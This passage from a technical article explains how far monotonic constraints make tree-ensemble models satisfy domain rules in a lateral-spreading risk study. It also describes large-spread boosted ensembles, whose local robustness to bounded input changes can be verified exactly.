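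| Model | Groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no constraints | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | 82.5% |
| XGBoost, three features constrained | Broken | Proved | Broken | Broken | 69.3% |
| EBM, no constraints | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | 80.1% |
| EBM, shaking constrained | Broken | Proved | Broken | Broken | 70.5% |
| EBM, all features constrained | Broken | Proved | Proved | Proved | 67.2% |

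The constraints fixed the shaking rule but not the groundwater rule, because they control the direction of an effect, not the level of the output. The predicted risk can fall at every step as groundwater gets deeper and still be above 50% at 5 metres. In the fully constrained EBM, the solver found a site with groundwater at 5.003 metres, 3 metres from an open slope, where the predicted risk was 50.3%.

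Such rules are much easier to check if the model is constrained to be monotonic in every feature. The highest risk within a box of inputs is then always at the same corner, so one evaluation there is enough. For the groundwater rule, that corner has the shallowest groundwater below 5 metres, zero distance to an open slope, the steepest ground and the strongest shaking.

A broken rule does not always indicate a serious fault. Testing the unconstrained XGBoost model on a grid of 1.6 billion inputs revealed no breach of the distance rule, while the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. That breach occurs only between 2.500 and 2.505 km, so a limit of 2.51 km would have avoided it. But the same model broke the groundwater rule at every limit Kumar tried, from 3 to 6 metres.

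Constraining XGBoost removed more than half of its accuracy advantage over always predicting "no spreading", which would be right for about 58% of the sites. None of the 33 model variants had both accuracy above 80% and full compliance with the shaking rule.

Kumar attributes the breaches to sparse data. That explanation is plausible for the distance rule, since only four sites in the data meet its conditions. It is less plausible for the shaking rule, because constraining shaking alone reduced the EBM's accuracy on test data by 9.6 percentage points, and correcting an error confined to regions with few sites could hardly reduce it that much. The unconstrained models had probably learned a real pattern in the data. All the sites come from one earthquake, so the strength of shaking may partly indicate location and therefore soil conditions that the models don't include. A constraint would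 probably reduce accuracy less where the data follow the expected direction.

### Keeping thresholds apart

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* describes restricted models, called large-spread ensembles, in which any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees must be more than 2k apart, where k is the most a feature may change. With k = 0.05 in the admissions example, a threshold of 8.60 in tree A would rule out the threshold of 8.68 in tree B. The training program, an extension of the boosting library LightGBM, records the thresholds each tree uses and prevents later trees from using any that are too close to them.

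This makes local robustness easy to check. The range of values within k of an input is 2k wide, so for each feature it can contain thresholds from at most one tree. An attacker can therefore push each tree to its worst reachable leaf without affecting the others. Adding up these leaf values gives the exact answer in time proportional to the number of nodes, whereas for ordinary ensembles it gives only a rough bound. If the limit on the attacker applies to the number of changed features or to their total change, the problem remains NP-hard, but a method like the one used for knapsack problems works well in practice.

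When each feature could change separately by up to k, the restriction didn't reduce accuracy, to the nearest percentage point, on any of the three main datasets. With the other kinds of limit, the largest loss was 3 points, on webspam. On two Twitter spam datasets with only 15 and 25 features, accuracy fell by at most 2 points. An earlier version that used majority voting had 85% accuracy on webspam at a setting where the boosted version reached 97%.

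Checking 500 inputs from the Fashion-MNIST image dataset took 4 seconds at the largest k, compared with 3,448 seconds for silva on an ordinary model of the same size. On MNIST, silva was about as fast or faster.

The tests did not cover glitches, but the definition implies some limits on them. If the thresholds that cause a glitch are in different trees, its outer inputs must be more than 2k apart. With features scaled from 0 to 1 and k = 0.015, that is 3% of the feature's range. The breast cancer glitch described earlier spans only 1.6%, so it could occur only if both of its thresholds were in the same tree. The definition does not limit how close thresholds within one tree can be. It does prevent different trees from sharing a threshold, so crossing one threshold changes the output of only one tree.

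The restriction is severe for yes/no features. All useful thresholds on such a feature separate the same two values, and training normally puts these thresholds in the same place, so only one tree can use the feature. This could be a problem for datasets with many categories.

Large-spread training also doesn't make feature sensitivity easy to check. In the subset-sum reduction by Varshney and colleagues, every tree tests a different feature, so the ensemble meets the large-spread condition for any k. Deciding whether such a model is sensitive to a single feature is therefore still NP-complete.
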